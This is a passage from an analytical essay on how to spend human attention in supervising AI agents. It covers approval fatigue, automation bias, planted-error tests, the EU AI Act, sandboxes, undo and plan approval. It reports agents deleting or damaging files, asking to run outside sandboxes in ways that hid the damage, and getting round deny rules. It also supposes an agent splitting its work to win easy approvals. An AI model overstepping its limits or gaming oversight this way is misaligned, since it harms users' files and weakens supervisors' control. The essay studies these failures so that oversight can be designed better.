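| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

There are only 168 hours in a week, so an engineer couldn't read all of this output even without sleeping. Much of it, such as routine code and notes on intermediate steps, presumably didn't need reading. But an engineer who read for an hour each working day would get through only about 1% of the total. Reading twice as fast would raise this to 2%, so choosing what to read matters far more than reading speed.

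Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and using one agent to review another's output. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. These percentages don't measure how much of an employee's day this work takes up. Some meta-work may save attention later. If an employee spends two hours building a tool that saves ten minutes a day, they recover the time after 12 working days.

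Agents that can't convey urgency make the choice harder. In one interview, an engineer compared them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much alarm as a badly cut finger. It would help if agents attached an accurate estimate of v to each request. Hochstein connects the complaint with a much older paper on making automation a "team player", which argued that an agent needs to track what the people around it are doing and intend to do.

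Output also rose. According to the Korean summary, the number of code changes saved per engineer was 5.1 times its December 2025 level. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and agents' code was no more likely than people's to be deleted or reversed later. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Those whose work suited agents best may have started first. A low rate of reversals is also weaker evidence that the code is good if nobody has time to read it and find its faults.

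The figures come from one company, Anthropic, whose engineers are unusual. In an earlier study, Anthropic acknowledged that they were in a privileged position, with early access to new tools. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in showing that they do a lot of work. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee who described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything", so some of the use may reflect the company's expectations more than what helps its staff.

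The 80% figure is particularly hard to interpret because elapsed time may include hours when nobody was at work. Suppose an agent works for three hours during the day, waits a total of half an hour for answers, and asks its last question at 6 pm. If the employee replies at 9 am, the agent has spent 15.5 of 18.5 hours waiting, or 84% of the session, although only half an hour of that wait fell within office hours.

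Hochstein's more basic objection is that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses hardly any computing power, but keeping it busy takes up a person's time. A wait is worth preventing only if it delays something useful and the delay does more harm than diverting someone's attention to prevent it. If many of the requests were about minor matters such as juice boxes, the employees may have been right to let the agents wait.

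## How workload changes the supervisor's reliability

The value of a review is *q* × *d* × L, where *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a fault. The examples so far have kept *d* the same for any number of reviews, but a real supervisor's *d* depends on workload. It falls when there is too much to check and can also fall when there are almost no faults to find.

### Too many reviews

Suppose agents take 100 actions in a day, ten of them faulty. A filter ranks the actions by risk, and the top 30 contain eight of the faults. The table shows what the supervisor catches if *d* drops as the number of reviews grows. All the figures are invented.

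| Actions reviewed | Faults among them | *d* | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 0.85 | **6.8** | 3.2 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

A supervisor who reviews everything sees all ten faults but catches only two. To match how well they do with 30 reviews, they would need a *d* of 0.68 across all 100.

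If F(n) is the number of faults among the *n* riskiest actions and d(n) is the chance of catching each one, the supervisor catches F(n) × d(n). One more review increases this only if

F′(n) × d(n) > F(n) × [−d′(n)].

The left side is the expected number of faults the supervisor catches in the next review, and the right side is the expected number they miss in all the other reviews because of the extra load. Going from 30 reviews to 50 adds one fault, which the supervisor has a 60% chance of catching. But *d* falls by 0.25 for the other eight faults, so the supervisor catches two fewer of those on average.

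The example uses one value of *d* for the whole day, which makes sense if a supervisor who expects 100 reviews hurries through all of them. If the supervisor instead tires gradually and reviews the riskiest actions first, later reviews can't make earlier ones worse, so reviewing everything would waste time but wouldn't let more faults through. Supervisors can't choose that order with approval prompts, which pause an agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. The prompts arrive in the order the agent works, so the dangerous action may be the 90th.

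When reviews are tiring, the cost of asking (*c*) should include the extra faults the supervisor will miss later. Suppose one more check lowers *d* by one percentage point for the next 20 checks, each of an invoice with a 10% chance of being wrong. If a missed fault costs £520, the extra check adds an expected loss of 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 520 = £10.40, which raises *c* from £4 to £14.40. A check worth £5.20 is then no longer worthwhile, though it would be if *d* were fixed.

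### Simulated fatigue

Methods that learn which cases to hand to a person usually assume the person's accuracy stays constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with 50 on a typical day. Their system, FALCON, decides whether a classifier or a person should label each image, and counts how many the person has already labelled.

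FALCON assumes that accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls. If ρ is the number of cases the person has handled, accuracy is

w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ/ρ_peak)² up to the peak, and

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ_mid)]) after it.

Here w₀, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy. The workloads at the peak and halfway down the decline are ρ_peak and ρ_mid, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 80%, reaches about 95% within three cases, then falls to 92% after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80.

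Each case given to the person therefore makes them less accurate on later ones, so FALCON has to plan ahead. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with limits on the share of cases it could hand over. They tested it on photographs of everyday objects, photographs labelled by emotion, and microscope images of colon tissue and mouse bone. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four sets, whatever share of the cases went to the person. On the everyday objects, the classifier was right 65% of the time, while the simulated person's accuracy eventually sank to 40–50%. A method that uses only the person's average accuracy will keep handing over cases after the classifier has become the better choice.

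All the experts in these tests were simulated. They were as accurate on hard images as on easy ones. They also recovered only between sessions, so the results can't show whether a short break would help as much as giving cases to the classifier. FALCON was trained on the same kind of fatigue curve that the tests used. It still worked with curves steeper or flatter than usual, but a real reviewer's fatigue may not follow any of these curves.

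Turan applies the idea to the same 125 coding-agent actions that the three simulated reviewers labelled. A program called a guard scores each action for risk from 0 to 100, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)],

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, 60% reliable after 45, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. The table gives the share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer if the aim is to let through as little danger as possible.

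| Capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated the fatigue instead of measuring it in human reviewers. As the paper acknowledges, the drop in safety at high review rates follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. The results show that reviewing less can be safer if people tire in roughly this way, but they aren't evidence that people do.

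Even with a capacity of ten, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. In the model, an exhausted reviewer still stops a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, so reviewing an action is safer than letting it skip review. The guard was also poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, and about two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. Most of what a coding agent does is routine, so the best share to review in ordinary work is probably much lower. The calculation also leaves out the value of the reviewer's time, which is another reason to review less.

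*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes that each prompt in a ten-task session makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the prompting policies changes with the strength of this effect, so a company that wants to use a fatigue curve has to measure one. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered.

### What people do with approval prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as approval prompts increase in number. High approval rates are the most common evidence for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

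These rates alone prove little about how carefully people review commands. A perfectly careful person would approve 97% of an agent's commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they can say no. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they rarely have a reason to reject a routine command.

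A better test of a supervisor's reliability is to plant a fault and see whether they notice it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

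The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to differences between the testers who were still working after 50 prompts and those who had stopped.

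If the figures are even roughly right, fatigue explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early in the session. A company that cut prompts from 100 to 30 might raise *d* from 5% to 17%, but would have no reason to expect the 85% in the invented example.

A low *d* also means that fewer invoices are worth checking. For a clerk who catches every fault, an invoice was worth checking if its chance of being wrong was above 0.8%. That threshold rises to 4.5% with a *d* of 17%, and to 15% with a *d* of 5%. Invoices with new bank details have a 10% chance of being wrong, so they would no longer be worth checking late in the day, though the agent could still leave them unpaid until the morning.

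Many users stop reading permission prompts or switch them off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss the prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Among users of Anthropic's agent, 62% had told it to stop asking about shell commands or had used a mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

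The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

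People who approve an agent's prompts with little scrutiny may be checking the results instead, which is a sensible way to save attention. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after 50.2% of their requests. Even people who left all the coding to the agent often objected. However, code that agents wrote alone introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code people wrote alone, and users probably find these harder to notice than a visible fault such as a broken button.

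Checking afterwards also works only if the damage is reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm to somebody, and the rest described a possible attack or a weakness. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that could not be fully reversed.

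Zhong and colleagues identified the user's review as one of the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fall into both groups. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains, so a rested supervisor is little more likely than a tired one to catch a problem in it.

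The reports come mostly from complaints on the software site GitHub, and people who lost files have more reason to post than people who didn't. So the reports can't show how often agents do damage, or whether users who approve automatically suffer more of it. Failed review was seldom the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218.

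### "AI brain fry"

Supervising agents may also tire people in ways that affect the rest of their work. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies and defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the survey asked whether they had *ever* experienced it, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers are fatigued at any given time.

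According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, people whose work required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Those with brain fry reported 39% more major errors. Perceived productivity rose with the number of AI tools in use at once, peaked at three, and dropped beyond four.

The survey relies on what people reported about themselves at one point in time. Those who oversee many agents may simply have more demanding jobs, and people who feel exhausted may remember more of their mistakes. Boston Consulting Group, which ran the survey, also advises companies on AI. The peak at three tools doesn't establish a limit on fan-out, since three tools can need constant attention or almost none. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. The survey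 is a reason to measure a supervisor's errors as their number of agents grows, but it doesn't show how the two are related.

### Too little to find

A light workload can also make a supervisor less reliable. People watching for something rare tend to become less alert over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

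As agents improve, then, supervisors may become worse at catching the faults that remain, but fewer faults would still get through overall. By those figures, a supervisor checking 1,000 items would miss 35 faults if 500 were faulty (a 93% catch rate) and three if ten were faulty (a 70% catch rate). The danger is that a company may assume its supervisor still catches 93% of faults and let the agent handle larger payments than a 70% catch rate can justify.

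People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists chose correctly about 80% of the time when the suggested category was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

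Seeing an agent's conclusion can make a supervisor less careful even on the first review of the day, so this effect is distinct from fatigue. A clerk who sees "bank details verified" next to a payment may check it less carefully than one who sees only the details. The clerk's agreement is then weak evidence that the payment is right, because the clerk's judgment is no longer independent of the agent's.

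### Skills that fade

A supervisor who no longer does the work may slowly lose the ability to check it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, yet they have to take over in the cases it can't handle.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared examinations done without the system before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a large drop for experienced doctors over a few months. But the study didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so differences between the two groups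 of patients may explain some of the drop.

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, mostly junior, complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. The experiment was randomised, so the assistant probably caused the difference, but the quiz measured only what people remembered after one short task.

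Skill loss and fatigue need different remedies. FALCON assumes that a night's rest restores a tired reviewer. But rest does not help a clerk who has forgotten what a particular supplier's genuine invoices look like, and the clerk may not realise they have forgotten.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these problems into a more general argument that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. It argues that people have to supervise agents while the agents are working, because tests before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do and a check of the finished output misses some errors. Supervision takes concentration, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the task. Long use of automation weakens all three, and current designs make this worse because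 users have to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of actions and judge each approval prompt, with little help from the interface.

They also describe a possible feedback loop that arises because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired supervisor approves a confidently worded plan that is easy to skim more readily than a complicated one that spells out its uncertainties. If the developer counts both approvals as successes, training favours plans that discourage scrutiny, and the next supervisor checks them even less closely.

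The summary combines two causes. Leaving the work to a machine seems to weaken skill, and a clerk who did this without supervising at all would presumably lose skill even faster. Supervision itself mainly causes fatigue. Most of the evidence on skill comes from people who used AI as an assistant, for instance to write essays, rather than from people who spent months supervising agents. The feedback loop is a plausible consequence of training on approvals, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

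They answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. The difference is real, but the experienced users who watch and interrupt their agents instead of approving each step have already adapted to some extent.

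Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. Better tools also can't shorten shifts or restore lost skills.

The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail someone. The objection is still partly right, because if faults become rare enough, *q* × *d* × L falls below the cost of a check, and the company should drop the check even if its clerk is excellent. Their argument is strongest where L is so large that a check is worth doing however rarely the agent is wrong.

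### Effort worth keeping

If practice and independent thought keep *d* high, saving as much of the supervisor's attention as possible today could cause them to miss more faults later. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose deliberate friction. A supervisor might record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, say what evidence would change their mind before approving something important, or regularly do the task without AI.

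*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reports the best-known experiment on such measures. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing one ingredient to replace. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These three designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but people still followed some of them.

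Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which design to use, but a company can't ignore it, because people tend to work around safeguards they dislike, as they have with approval prompts. The designs were also most helpful to people who generally enjoy thinking hard, who may need such help least. These results come from a short online study in which people chose ingredients, so they may not apply to someone who checks payments every day for a year.

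Extra effort can be justified in the same way as any other use of attention. In the invented payments example, suppose the clerk checks five invoices a day that each have a 10% chance of being wrong and ten that each have a 1% chance. In a five-day week, the clerk checks 75 invoices, which contain three faults on average. Each missed fault loses £520, and a minute of the clerk's time costs £1.

| Deliberate effort | Cost per week | Rise in *d* needed to pay for it |
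|---|---|---|
| Process five invoices by hand each week (20 minutes) | £20 | 1.3 percentage points |
| Decide before seeing the agent's view, for new bank details only (2 extra minutes each) | £50 | 3.8 percentage points |
| Decide first on all 75 checks | £150 | 9.6 percentage points |

A little regular practice is worthwhile even if its effect is tiny. Deciding first on every invoice is harder to justify, because 50 of the 75 checks together contain only half a fault a week. Some effort is therefore worth keeping, mainly for practice and for the riskiest decisions. Friction on every prompt would add to the overload that lowers *d*.

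We can't tell from this how much *d* would rise. A company can find out by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and counting how many the clerk catches. They suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for someone who misses them. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which might help the clerk stay alert. But the estimates are rough. If the clerk catches 14 out of 20, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. At four minutes each, those 20 checks also cost £80 worth of attention. The clerk may reasonably see the planted errors as surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may start aiming for a good score rather than good work.

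Recording how long the clerk's checks take is easier than planting errors. If the checks get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated invoices take no longer than simple ones, the clerk may be paying less attention. But the clerk may also have become faster through practice, so a planted error is still the more direct test.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The degree of oversight must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would not normally count as high-risk.

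Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that the design enable overseers to remain aware of it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

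Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a company can send only the riskiest cases for review if that makes oversight more effective. It also sets no maximum workload or minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind describe what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Knowing about automation bias may not help a supervisor much after a long run of prompts.

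For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article specifies that, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If those two people each catch 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. At the 13.6% rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, they would catch only about 25%, and fewer if the same confident-looking match misled them both.

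## Making each check cheaper

A check's design partly determines how much attention it takes and how likely it is to catch a fault. A designer can shorten the check, make faults easier to see, or reduce the harm a missed fault does.

In this invented example, an agent's work has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost £500, and a reviewer who reads all of it catches the fault 80% of the time. The review is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × £500 = £8, but it takes ten minutes and costs £10 at £1 a minute, so it isn't worth doing. A summary cuts the review to three minutes but lowers the chance of catching the fault to 70%. The shorter review is worth £7 and costs £3, so it is worth doing. If the company can also undo the agent's work, a fault costs only £100. The full review is then worth £1.60 and the shorter one £1.40, both less than they cost.

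| Arrangement | Expected loss from faults | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £10.00 | none | £10.00 |
| Full review | £2.00 | £10.00 | £12.00 |
| Review of a summary | £3.00 | £3.00 | £6.00 |
| Undo, no review | £2.00 | none | **£2.00** |
| Undo and review of a summary | £0.60 | £3.00 | £3.60 |

The summary doesn't have to be very good, because even without undo, a three-minute review is worthwhile if it catches more than 30% of faults. The table leaves out the cost of building the undo feature, which a company would spread over many pieces of work.

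### Undo

An undo option helps only if someone notices the fault in time. Suppose a fault costs £50 if someone notices it in time and £500 otherwise. If people notice eight out of nine faults in time, the average loss is £100. If they notice only half, the average loss rises to £275, and the three-minute review becomes worthwhile again.

Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage. In the reports that recorded whether and when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. People rarely report damage they never notice, so the true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher.

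Version control lets programmers undo changes by storing earlier versions of a project's files. But it covers only the files they have chosen to track, and an agent can also delete the stored versions. In 42% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, the damage extended beyond the project.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, while the original files stay unchanged. YoloFS also saves the state after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed, so the agent can reverse its own mistakes without asking anyone.

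A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command meant to tidy the layout of code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code asked the user in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it took the damage for part of the job. For example, the agent considered it normal for a script to copy the source code to a new folder and then delete the original.

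The original files survived in those three tasks too, but a user would have had to spot the problem in the final review, and the test had no real users. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice.

Some actions can't be undone, such as an agent reading a password. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack. YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens a file containing secrets. It may be possible to delay an action that can't be reversed. For instance, a company could hold its agent's payments until 5 pm so that the clerk can cancel one during the day, though suppliers would wait a few hours longer.

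### Restricted environments

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can access only certain files or services. If none of these are important, the agent can run routine commands without asking the supervisor for approval.

Zhong and colleagues compared how many times several coding agents prompted the user on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox and prompts the user only when a command has to run outside it. YoloFS prompts the user when a command tries to reach a file outside the project.

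| Agent | Prompts per task inside the project | Prompts per task outside it | Prompts per task overall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Codex | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Copilot | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 75% |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's prompts without lowering its success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, so a supervisor whose agents mostly work elsewhere would see a smaller one. The overall figures also include tasks that reached files through links.

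A script answered the prompts and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so the test didn't measure how long people would take or how carefully they would read. The test also left out the final review that YoloFS requires. If answering a prompt takes 15 seconds, half a prompt fewer per task saves 7.5 seconds, and a review longer than that would cancel the saving. The comparison should be more favourable to YoloFS on long tasks, where one review can replace dozens of prompts. Anthropic has also made an automated check the default in Claude Code, so the table doesn't show how many prompts Claude Code users now get.

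Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as building or testing a program, and the agent then asks to run the command outside the sandbox. Codex did this in all 11 tasks with hidden damage, and its requests didn't reveal the damage. A supervisor who agrees removes the protection just when it is needed. Repeated requests can also lead people to switch the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues identified a badly fitting sandbox as a cause in 41 of their 290 reports. Sandboxes also don't protect the files inside them, even when they stay on.

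### Standing rules and automatic approval

A standing rule lets a supervisor answer a recurring question once, but choosing what the rule should cover is difficult. Many tools let users allow or forbid particular commands, but a computer has many ways to do the same thing. If a user forbids the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with a short Python program.

Rules about commands can also be too narrow to save any work. Codex sometimes wrapped a simple edit in a script of up to 330 characters. A rule allowing that exact script will probably never apply again, while a rule allowing every edit of the same type covers far more than the user meant to approve. In YoloFS, users set rules for files and folders instead. A read-only rule on a folder applies whichever command the agent uses, and the agent can't change the rule.

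Software can also determine which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its developers sorted actions by whether they can be reversed. Scrolling down a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether they need approval.

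Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. Six thought it shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a shopping basket, while two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Three disliked having to approve a change of plan that they had just requested. A company could remove that last prompt without risk, because the user approved the change by requesting it.

Automatic approval will sometimes let a dangerous action through, but it should be judged against what a person would catch. Suppose software approves 950 of an agent's 1,000 actions, and one of the 950 would cause a £500 loss. If the supervisor were prompted to approve each of the 950 instead, at 15 seconds each, the work would take almost four hours and cost £237.50 at £1 a minute. If the supervisor refused dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the prompts would prevent an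 average loss of only £68. They would be worth answering only if the dangerous action cost more than about £1,750. For actions that harmful, the company needs a better check than a routine prompt.

### Suggestions not worth reading

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. Reading a suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) works out when the assistant should withhold a suggestion.

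Let V be the time it takes to read the suggestion, E the time to edit it after accepting it, and W the time to write the code by hand. If *p* is the probability that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion takes an average of V + *p*E + (1 − *p*)W, plus any time τ the programmer spends waiting for it. Hiding it takes W. The assistant should therefore show it only if

*p* > (V + τ) / (W − E).

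If reading takes 6 seconds, editing 10 and writing 40, the threshold is 6/(40 − 10) = 20%. If the programmer also waits 3 seconds, it rises to (6 + 3)/30 = 30%. This is Horvitz's action threshold with time as the measure of utility, and Horvitz co-wrote the paper.

The researchers couldn't estimate the reading, editing and writing times reliably, so they predicted only the probability of acceptance. They used two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. A first model predicted from the code alone whether a suggestion was worth generating. If the prediction was unclear, the assistant generated a suggestion and a second model determined whether to show it.

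On logs not used to train the models, a strict filter could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A looser filter could have hidden 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 suggestions. Its times are invented, including the 30 seconds of writing that each accepted suggestion is assumed to save.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
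|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden suggestions the programmer would have accepted | 13 | 46 |
| Net time saved if reading takes 6 seconds | 19 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Net time saved if reading takes 2 seconds | 2 minutes | −5 minutes |

The looser filter can therefore waste time if programmers dismiss bad suggestions at a glance. It would still make the acceptance rate look much better, raising it from 22.5% to about 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few of the useful suggestions the filter would hide.)

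Nobody used the filter in the study, so the logs can't show whether it would make programmers faster. The logs also don't record what a programmer was doing between suggestions, which matters because a suggestion that is useless to someone reading documentation may be welcome a minute later. In an earlier study, 21 programmers labelled their own activity, and adding those labels raised prediction accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

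Mozannar and colleagues also found a danger in choosing suggestions by how likely programmers are to accept them. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model to pick the suggestion length that programmers were most likely to accept. When at least the first line of the solution was already in place, the chosen length fell within the first fifth of the full solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. People readily accept tiny suggestions because they contain little that could be wrong, but they then have to check many of them. An agent that aims for a high approval rate could likewise split its work into many small pieces that are easy to approve individually but tiring to supervise.

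### One plan instead of many steps

A supervisor can also approve a plan at the start instead of each step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a job has 20 steps, with a 10% chance that the agent has misunderstood the task and a 5% chance that it makes a slip. Either would cost £200. Reading the plan takes three minutes and reveals 80% of misunderstandings, so it saves an average of £16. Approving every step takes ten minutes in total. A single step seldom reveals a misunderstanding, so if these approvals catch a fifth of both kinds of fault, they save an average of £6. Approving the plan is the better check, but it doesn't catch slips, which still cost an average of £10 and need another safeguard, such as tests or undo.

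Magentic-UI lets users edit its plan before it starts. Someone who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop might see that the plan is to search Amazon, and change it to use Microsoft's own shop. Seven of the 12 people in the study edited plans, mostly to add preferences the agent had no information about. But ten also tried to change the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. People don't always know what they want until they see some results, so one approval at the start may not be enough.

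Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI with simulated users on 162 questions that required web searches, files or code. The simulated user was a language model that could comment on the plan, help when the agent got stuck, and supply an answer if the agent had none.

| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | none |
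| A more capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model with notes on how to solve the question | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated users did more than the table shows. They also reviewed plans, and the user with notes supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, which alone could account for most of the 21.6-point improvement. The experiment didn't test planning separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from agreeing on a plan. It also didn't measure the effort a real person would have needed.

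A more basic problem is that an agent may not follow its plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Several judged the finished work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." This shortcut would be much safer if software compared the agent's actions with the plan and alerted the supervisor to differences. Magentic-UI does part of this by asking for approval when it changes its plan, but the agent itself has to notice the change.

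### Effects instead of commands

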